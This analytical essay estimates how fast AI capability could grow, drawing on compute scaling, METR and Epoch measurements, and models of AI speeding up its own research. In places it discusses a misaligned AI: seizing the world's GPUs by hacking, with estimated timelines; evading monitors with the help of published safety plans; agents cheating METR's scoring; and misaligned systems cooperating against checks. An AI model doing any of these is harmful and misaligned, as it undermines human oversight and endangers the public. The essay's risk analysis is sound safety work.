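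The brain may even be evidence that better software is possible. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen observes that people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data than AI models do. Cannell himself estimated that GPT-3 trained on about 50 human lifetimes of experience, and GPT-4 perhaps on 1,000. His explanation is that a developer can spend the same compute on a huge model that learns from one lifetime or on a model a hundredth of the size that learns from many. A model that learns from less data therefore doesn't necessarily need less compute.

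Steven Byrnes also reasons from the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion to Cannell's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he takes the brain as proof that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and he expects a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly. The two disagree about whether today's AI already learns in roughly the way the brain does. If Byrnes is right that it doesn't, a new idea could start a takeoff without anyone first building more computing hardware.

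Cannell himself says in a footnote that he has found potential for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement here and there, though he thinks AI will need much of that just to reach powerful AGI.

### Taking chips instead of making them

The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors noted that an AI could also seize existing computing power. An AI that did this by hacking would not have to wait the years it takes to build new chip factories.

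Cannell estimated how far this would get an AI. He assumed that the world had at most a million high-end GPUs in 2023, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each level beyond it would take ten times as many as the last. The table shows how long each level would take if an AI controlled all of these GPUs.

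| Training run | If human level takes 10²⁴ operations | If human level takes 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| First level above human | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Second level | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Third level | 12 days | 3.2 years |

In the case that needs less computing power, Cannell's figures imply that an AI would gain two levels in about 31 hours and the third after 13 days, though he thought it might gain all three in a week.

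He gave this scenario a low probability because several things would have to go right for the AI. While still near human level, it would have to control most of the world's GPUs for at least a day without anyone stopping it. It would need a far better design than its competitors had. Training would have to work almost as well across scattered data centers as in one place, or each run could take 10 to 100 times longer. And the computing power needed for human-level AI would have to be near the bottom of his range.

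His calculation also depends on how many chips there are to take. With ten million GPUs of the same speed, all three levels in the lower-compute case would require 31 hours.

However, an AI that could seize most of the world's GPUs could probably already do $1 billion in damage without help from safety plans. At Cannell's price of about $27,000 each, a million GPUs were worth $27 billion. Stolen chips might therefore take an AI quickly through the gap for human extinction, but it would probably have passed through the gap for smaller disasters without them.

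### What does 90 times the compute buy?

Most AI companies get their chips by paying for them, and scaling laws estimate what they get in return. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For example, if the model gives the right token a probability of one in seven, the loss on that token is ln 7, or about 1.95. E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms add up to the *reducible loss*.

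To halve the term for model size, a developer needs 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the term for data takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is

C = 6 × N × D.

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times the compute. (A developer who already divides compute in the best way between size and data can't do it more cheaply.)

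Hoffmann's team used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The next table starts from Chinchilla and assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

| Times the reducible loss halves | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Years at 4.5-fold growth |
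|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 91 | 1.81 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 8,300 | 1.75 | 6 |
| 3 | 32 trillion | 2,400 trillion | 760,000 | 1.72 | 9 |

Each halving takes about three years at that rate. It would take just over four years if compute only tripled annually, and six and a half if compute only doubled. The first halving makes the model about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens instead of seven.

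The exact factor is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the original data and got different exponents. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, or about two and a half years. Both sets of exponents imply steeply diminishing returns, which is the best support for Park's claim that scaling constrains progress.

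### Why loss is a poor guide to danger

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to anything dangerous. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to break into computers. If learning this skill cut a model's loss on those tokens by 3, its average loss would fall by only 0.0003. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25, so a developer watching the average would barely notice the change. The skill might arrive earlier or later than one would expect from the loss curve.

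A fall in the loss from 1.81 to 1.75 could also make a large difference to a long task, as in the earlier calculation with 100 steps, or it could come from improvements that don't matter for the task. Either way, the rate of three years per halving doesn't limit how fast AI can learn to do harm.

The formula covers *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, but developers now also rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a version of its V3 model, on tasks with answers that a computer could check. The share of problems it solved on the first try in a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The gain didn't come from more parameters or more internet text.

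Models can also improve by running for longer. When R1-Zero answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, its score rose to 86.7%. The largest single gain in Epoch AI's record of leading models came with o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering.

Reinforcement learning and longer running times both need compute, so they don't fully escape Cannell's constraint. A company that uses only 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that part up to a hundredfold without buying more chips, but only once. Longer running times reduce the number of copies that can run, so chips that can run 6,400 copies giving one answer each can run only 100 copies giving 64 answers each. A misaligned AI would therefore have to choose between many quick agents and a few careful ones.

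Longer running times also affect the gap more directly, because a model can cross P without a new training run to mark the change. A developer may test a model, find it too weak to exploit any safety plan, and release it. Months later, if somebody lets it run 100 times longer or gives it better tools, the same model may be able to do serious damage with the plans.

### Chips, power and text

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. They expected electricity to be the first limit. Their median estimate was that it would allow a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The supply of chips would allow a run about 50,000 times the size, limited mainly by the packaging of advanced chips and the production of fast memory. Data would allow about 80,000 times, counting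 images and video as well as text.

GPT-4's training run was about 34 times the size of Chinchilla's, so the limit on electricity would stop training runs a little short of the third halving in the table. By late 2026, some of that growth has already happened. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 finished training in 2022, they would now be about 250 times its size. They could then grow only by another factor of 40 by 2030, which isn't enough to halve the reducible loss once more.

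Text may run out sooner. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. The second halving in the table requires two-thirds of this stock, and the third requires eight times the entire stock. Developers can train on the same text several times or have models write new text. Reinforcement learning also generates practice material, at least for tasks where a computer can check the result.

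These forecasts date from 2024, and developers have strong reasons to find ways around each limit. For example, they could spread a training run over several sites if one site couldn't get enough power. But they have much less choice over a period as short as six months. Cannell put the lead time for new GPUs at months or years, and a power line or chip factory that isn't already under construction won't be ready in time. If AI becomes vastly more capable within such a period, most of the gain will have to come from using existing chips better.

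### Does AI have to learn on the job?

Even with unlimited chips, AI might progress slowly if it could learn some things only by doing them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra. An AI that books flights or drives cars has to meet unusual cases and learn from its failures. This takes time, and people may not want it to practise on them. Narayanan thinks much of the learning has to happen inside organisations doing real work.

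Narayanan also distinguished tasks by how much harm a mistake does. An AI research assistant that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing wastes money. He thought this explained why research tools were already useful while shopping agents were not. He had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone could make agents reliable.

Cotra replied that AI might transfer what it learns in simulations to the real world. A model that had practised video games ten million times might need only 10,000 examples of legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She also thought that AI's unreliability might come mostly from a couple of missing skills, such as noticing its own errors. If so, an AI that learned to correct itself wouldn't need separate practice at every job. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games or simulations would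 count against his view.

They disagreed even more about adoption. Narayanan expects AI to change the world gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Cotra answered that this is how long it will take for every job to change, and that her worry is the first place where something goes badly wrong. Hospitals and courts may adopt AI slowly, but regulation and customers' preferences don't hold back criminals. She also fears that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so the public will see little until very capable systems arrive.

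Narayanan's argument about adoption is convincing for economic growth but much less so for misaligned AI. A system inside an AI company already has access to code, chips and other models, whether or not outside institutions such as hospitals trust it. Slow adoption still helps by keeping AI away from bank accounts, power grids and weapons, which raises both thresholds.

His argument about learning may also apply to harmful skills, which would give Park some unexpected support. An AI can't easily practise evading a company's monitors if it may not get a second try, and a published description of those monitors could replace some of that practice. If dangerous skills take a lot of real-world trial and error, an AI without the plans would need to be much more capable than one with them to succeed on its first attempt. The gap between the two would then be wide as well as slow to cross.

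Narayanan doesn't want safety to depend on such difficulties. He thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build up defences, which he compares to an immune system, while the models are still weak. Cotra was less sure that the defences would keep up, partly because misaligned AI systems might cooperate with each other instead of keeping each other in check.

In April 2025, Narayanan said it would be a "big shift" in his thinking if a general assistant that could send emails and book flights worked out of the box by 2026. AI agents have improved greatly since then, but no model in Hong's late 2026 tests on real office work met the standard for an employee. Impressive results on mathematics or coding don't settle this dispute, because in those fields a computer can check the answers and mistakes do little harm.

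### How long could compute hold AI in the gap?

Suppose an AI needs F times as much effective compute to reach U as to reach P, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The leading systems then spend

T = ln F / ln g

years in the gap. Nobody has measured F, but a value of 10 will do as an example.

| What drives progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Time in the gap if F is 10 |
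|---|---|---|
| More compute only | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| More compute, with software efficiency tripling each year | 13.5-fold | 11 months |
| Better software only | 100-fold | 6 months |

The last row comes from a commenter on Cannell's follow-up, who largely accepted his case against a takeoff in hours or days. The commenter still expected AI researchers, human and artificial, to improve software by about two orders of magnitude within 6 to 12 months, before slow changes in hardware held them back. At the fast end of that range, AI would cross the gap in three months. That would give Park's researchers time for one attempt with a safety plan, instead of six if progress depended on compute alone.

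A limit on chips can rule out a takeoff over a weekend and still not give people years to learn from their mistakes. How much time they get depends mostly on how far software can improve while the stock of chips stays fixed, and on whether finding those improvements takes more and more computing power for experiments.

Scaling also gives no value for F. If an AI that could exploit the plans needed only 10% more effective compute to do serious damage without them, it would cross the gap in about three weeks even at the slowest rate in the table. So Jay could accept everything Cannell says about the brain and still think the gap is narrow.

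Cannell hopes to achieve safety by testing new AI systems in simulated worlds, where they can fail without hurting anyone. He thinks gradual progress would allow many such tests. Like fake opportunities to escape, these tests would work best if the AI couldn't recognise them, so Park's advice about secrecy might also apply.

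## How fast has AI progress been?

When Park wrote in December 2022 that there was a strong empirical case for a slow takeoff, nobody had a good way to compare one year's AI progress with another's. Two of the best-known measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index, came later. On both, progress was already fast and has since sped up.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes people. For most tasks it hires professionals in software, machine learning or security and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes people t hours,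 the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k).

When t equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the time horizon. The other number, k, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) could do 14-hour tasks 50% of the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Those figures put k at about 0.5, and on the same curve the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about three minutes. This extrapolation is rough, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability. But an AI that gets only one chance to slip past a monitor needs high reliability, so its 50% horizon makes it look more dangerous than it is.

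A 14-hour horizon also doesn't mean an AI can do 14 hours of anyone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR times people who are new to the project, so someone who knew it well would probably be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

METR's first study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives shorter doubling times for recent models. The last column of the table applies them to the eightfold gap imagined earlier, between 10-hour and 80-hour tasks.

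| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to cross an eightfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 13 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 9 months |

The choice of tasks affects these figures. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later one made the trend steeper, though the models were the same. METR's range for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which would put the crossing at 11 to 16 months.

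### Why the latest horizons are hard to read

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with a range of about three to 12 hours.

In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Todd had guessed from Anthropic's benchmark scores that Mythos would have a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the suite was 30 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, it's impossible to tell how long tasks must be before its success rate drops to half.

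The results also depend on how METR counts cheating. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR has people check suspicious runs and rescore them. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks and cheats in a quarter of those passes. Its horizon is above 16 hours if the cheating counts as success, but below 16 hours if it counts as failure, because the pass rate drops to 45%. Throwing those runs out would make the rate 53% and put the horizon above 16 hours again. Cheating also matters to Park and Jay's dispute, because an agent that can find a hole in a scoring program may have some of the skill it needs to get round a safety check.

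On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to raise the ceiling of its tests by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

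Models' failure at designing evaluations gives Park some indirect support. An AI that hasn't read the safety plans has to guess what its overseers would think of checking, which seems closer to inventing a test than to fixing a bug. If models are good at hacking but poor at this kind of guessing, a published plan would make up for that weakness. An AI might then need to be much more capable to do serious damage without the plans than with them. The evidence is thin, though, because designing a test that METR would want to use is harder than guessing that some obvious test exists.

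### The Epoch index at 174

Epoch AI's index is less likely to run out of hard tasks because it combines many benchmarks. It places models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. A model can therefore get a score without being tested on every benchmark.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The record had been 162 in June, and would have reached only about 168 by November if it had kept rising at the pace since September 2024, about 14 points a year.

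Part of that jump may come from changes in the scale. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's earlier figure, and GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by the time Fable 5.2 overtook it. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI has also rebuilt its calculation to estimate uncertainty better. If three of the 12 points since June are due to rescoring, the remaining nine still amount to about 22 a year. But revisions of two or three points make a narrow gap even harder to locate on the index.

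An earlier acceleration is better established. Epoch AI dates it to 2024 and notes that METR's horizons began growing about 40% faster around October of that year, roughly when companies began to release reasoning models and use more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration on four measures and didn't find it on one, which is based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. In that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. A harmful skill that companies don't train for might therefore be improving at the older, slower rate.

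### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on recent progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

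METR's main public estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To measure acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first. The table shows METR's results for progress since October 2025, and how long it would take at the new pace to cross a gap that would have taken 12 months at the earlier pace.

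| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend | Duration of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 6.3 months |
| Lowest result from other analyses | 1.1 | 10.9 months |
| Highest result from other analyses | 2.9 | 4.1 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 8.6 months |

The 95% confidence interval for the main analysis runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

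METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the acceleration, so if the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or about 38% of all current progress. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon.

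*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same main figures and adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's account of most of the evidence that AI is the cause.

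Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither gives much reason to doubt the figure of 1.9. Stronger reasons are that Anthropic's models have nearly maxed out some benchmarks and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow.

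Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, defined roughly as doubling the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

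METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with private data, METR and Anthropic couldn't settle whether the models had passed this threshold, which Anthropic had defined in advance. The point at which a model could use safety plans to do serious damage has no agreed definition, so researchers might well not notice when a model reaches it.

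### Real work inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own work. On one extrapolation, the leading models of 1 September 2026 should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes OpenAI's data implied for real work, and 177 times the roughly nine minutes Google's implied.

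The difference is large, but some of it may come from the extrapolation. Opus 4.6 managed only one hour at 80% success in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks, much faster than any trend METR has measured. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could do as specified, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than a fifth were impossible, no AI could reach 80%.

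Even if horizons on real work were always 133 times shorter than on benchmarks, they would still double just as often. Naam's finding about growth is more relevant to the speed of progress. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If AI keeps improving more slowly on messy tasks, and serious damage requires such tasks, AI might take much longer to cross the gap than the benchmark trends suggest. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish this.

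### The record of forecasts

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on general questions) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

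Todd also compared forecasts of revenue with actual revenue, which a company can't raise by training its models on test questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By his count, it was $100 billion in July.

Revenue can also mislead because total growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. In his spring article, Todd put leading companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If the slower company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold while the other grows tenfold, the total grows about fourfold. Once the two have equal revenue, the total grows nearly sevenfold at the same rates.

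People close to the research made the same mistake. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In spring, Todd thought the jump to Mythos was most likely a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. He said further big releases above the trend on the Epoch index would be one sign of a real acceleration, and Fable 5.2 was such a release.

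This record shows that Park's expectation of slow progress was a common error. The next forecasts won't necessarily be too low as well, but anyone who now expects the gap to leave ample time should explain why they aren't repeating that error.

### Was it slow?

Park quoted Cannell to argue against a takeoff of hours or days, and no such takeoff has happened. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Less than three years later, Opus 4.6 reached about 14 hours, about 240 times as long, or nearly eight doublings. Developers released dozens of models along the way, and researchers could study them. Weaker systems also earned a lot of money and changed how AI companies work before anyone built a vastly superhuman one. All of this fits the kind of slow takeoff that Park's argument needed.

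This pace isn't slow in the ordinary sense. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Park's researchers would have time for only about half as many attempts. The pace has risen at least once, and probably twice, since he wrote, so an average since 2022 would overstate how long the next gap will last.

Most of these measurements also cover progress towards human-level AI, which is where takeoff starts, so they can't show how long takeoff will last. The data from inside Anthropic are the most relevant because AI now does a substantial part of the research. They point towards a faster takeoff than Park expected, especially if the acceleration can sustain itself.

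### Was it continuous?

AI progress has been continuous by AI Impacts' standard, under which a jump must equal at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra equaled about four months of progress. Todd estimates that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, so it arrived roughly four months early.

A four-month step could still matter a great deal if the gap is narrow, because it might skip the gap. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because their scores keep the later results above the old trend.

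A mixture of a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. The lasting acceleration would then be smaller than 1.9, but there would also be a real jump. The gap between AI that could exploit safety plans and AI that needs no such help to do serious damage might contain no finished model if it lay at the level of the jump, but would contain several if it lay a little higher.

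The unreleased models also suggest that Anthropic sees smaller steps than the public does. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The LessWrong user thinks each pair consists of different saved versions from the same training run. If so, Anthropic may have systems to study that fall between its public releases, provided that it stops to test them.

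### Did more compute cause it?

Epoch AI's data show rapid growth in computing power but not the kind of acceleration that METR found. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents, because newer hardware does this work more efficiently than its raw speed suggests. That lets companies run many more agents, but it doesn't by itself make training runs larger.

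METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute could still be responsible for much of the underlying progress. Cotra reasons that if all the extra progress came from better software, software must now be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. To see what this implies, call the earlier contributions of compute and software c and s, and the increase in software's pace m. Doubling the total while compute keeps its old pace means

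c + m × s = 2 × (c + s).

If m is 3, c equals s, so compute's share of progress has fallen from half to a quarter. If m is 2.5, its share has fallen from a third to a sixth. Park's description of progress as constrained by scaling was therefore reasonable for the years before October 2025, but it fits Anthropic's past year much less well.

Training runs are only one use of compute, however. Researchers also need it to test ideas, and an AI that thinks up ten times as many experiments is of limited use if the company can run only one of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which

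software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in proportional terms. Multiplying that by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says instead that only research labour has accelerated, while compute has kept growing at its old rate. He also thinks part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, especially through reinforcement learning. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might help decide between these accounts, but Anthropic redacted them.

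## Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

If AI systems can find better software for themselves, each improvement might speed up the search for the next one without any more chips. This self-sustaining acceleration is called a *software intelligence explosion*. It would undercut Park's reply to Jay, because progress would no longer have to wait for chip factories and power lines, and AI might cross the same gap in weeks.

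In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue from preliminary evidence that this is possible. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture.

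### More researchers on the same chips

Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

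If better software halves the compute each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement, which will probably be harder to find. Whether the extra researchers outweigh the added difficulty depends on the *returns to research effort*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

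Suppose a company has put 100 units of effort into research so far, and its AI workforce supplies another 100 units a year. Cumulative effort doubles after one year. If r is 1, efficiency doubles as well, so the workforce now supplies 200 units a year and needs another year to double the total again, from 200 to 400. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and the next doubling takes only six months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises just 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 17 months. (This simplifies by letting the workforce grow only at the end of each doubling.)

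Economists usually write the same idea as a growth equation. If A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much additional labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β),

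where c is a constant. The returns r are λ divided by β. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and progress slows as software improves. If r is above 1, each improvement makes progress faster.

The table applies this to a gap that takes a tenfold increase in effective compute to cross. It uses a β of 1 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes 4.5 months, which Chan's team also assumes.

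| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time in the gap if it starts at full automation | Time in the gap if it starts nine doublings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | 19 months | about 10 years |
| 1 | 100% | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 87% | 13 months | under 4 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | 11 months | 4 weeks |
| 1.9 | 54% | 8 months | 1 day |

The value of r has little effect on how quickly AI crosses a gap that it reaches at the start, but an enormous effect if AI reaches the gap after software has become about 500 times as efficient. The gap for $1 billion in damage probably lies early in this process or before it, so even a true explosion might not make AI cross it quickly. The gap for human extinction may well lie later.

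Software can't keep improving like this forever. Chan's team notes that computational and physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Nine doublings would use up most of the "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude that Cannell thought were available.

### How strong is the evidence that r is above 1?

Chan and colleagues list four things that could stop or slow the loop: diminishing returns, a shortage of compute and data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that simply take time. The estimates of r account for diminishing returns. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, and AI research has presumably used up some of its easiest ideas too.

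Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan's team averaged the underlying figures, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This projection holds only if AI has fully automated the research, r stays constant, and nothing else slows progress.

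The 90% intervals around those estimates are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three subfields. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Language models matter most here, so this is some support for an explosion.

The 17-month estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most models of research assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems can't be solved until others are. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. But the calculation starts from today's pace, which millions of automated researchers might raise immediately.

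Chan's team also gives reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may credit researchers with progress that depended on having more of it. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the names on published papers, which could bias the result either way. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining and treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Both omissions could make the estimates of r too low.

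No one has tested these equations on growth as fast as an intelligence explosion would be, either. Economists have checked them against industries that improve by a few percent a year.

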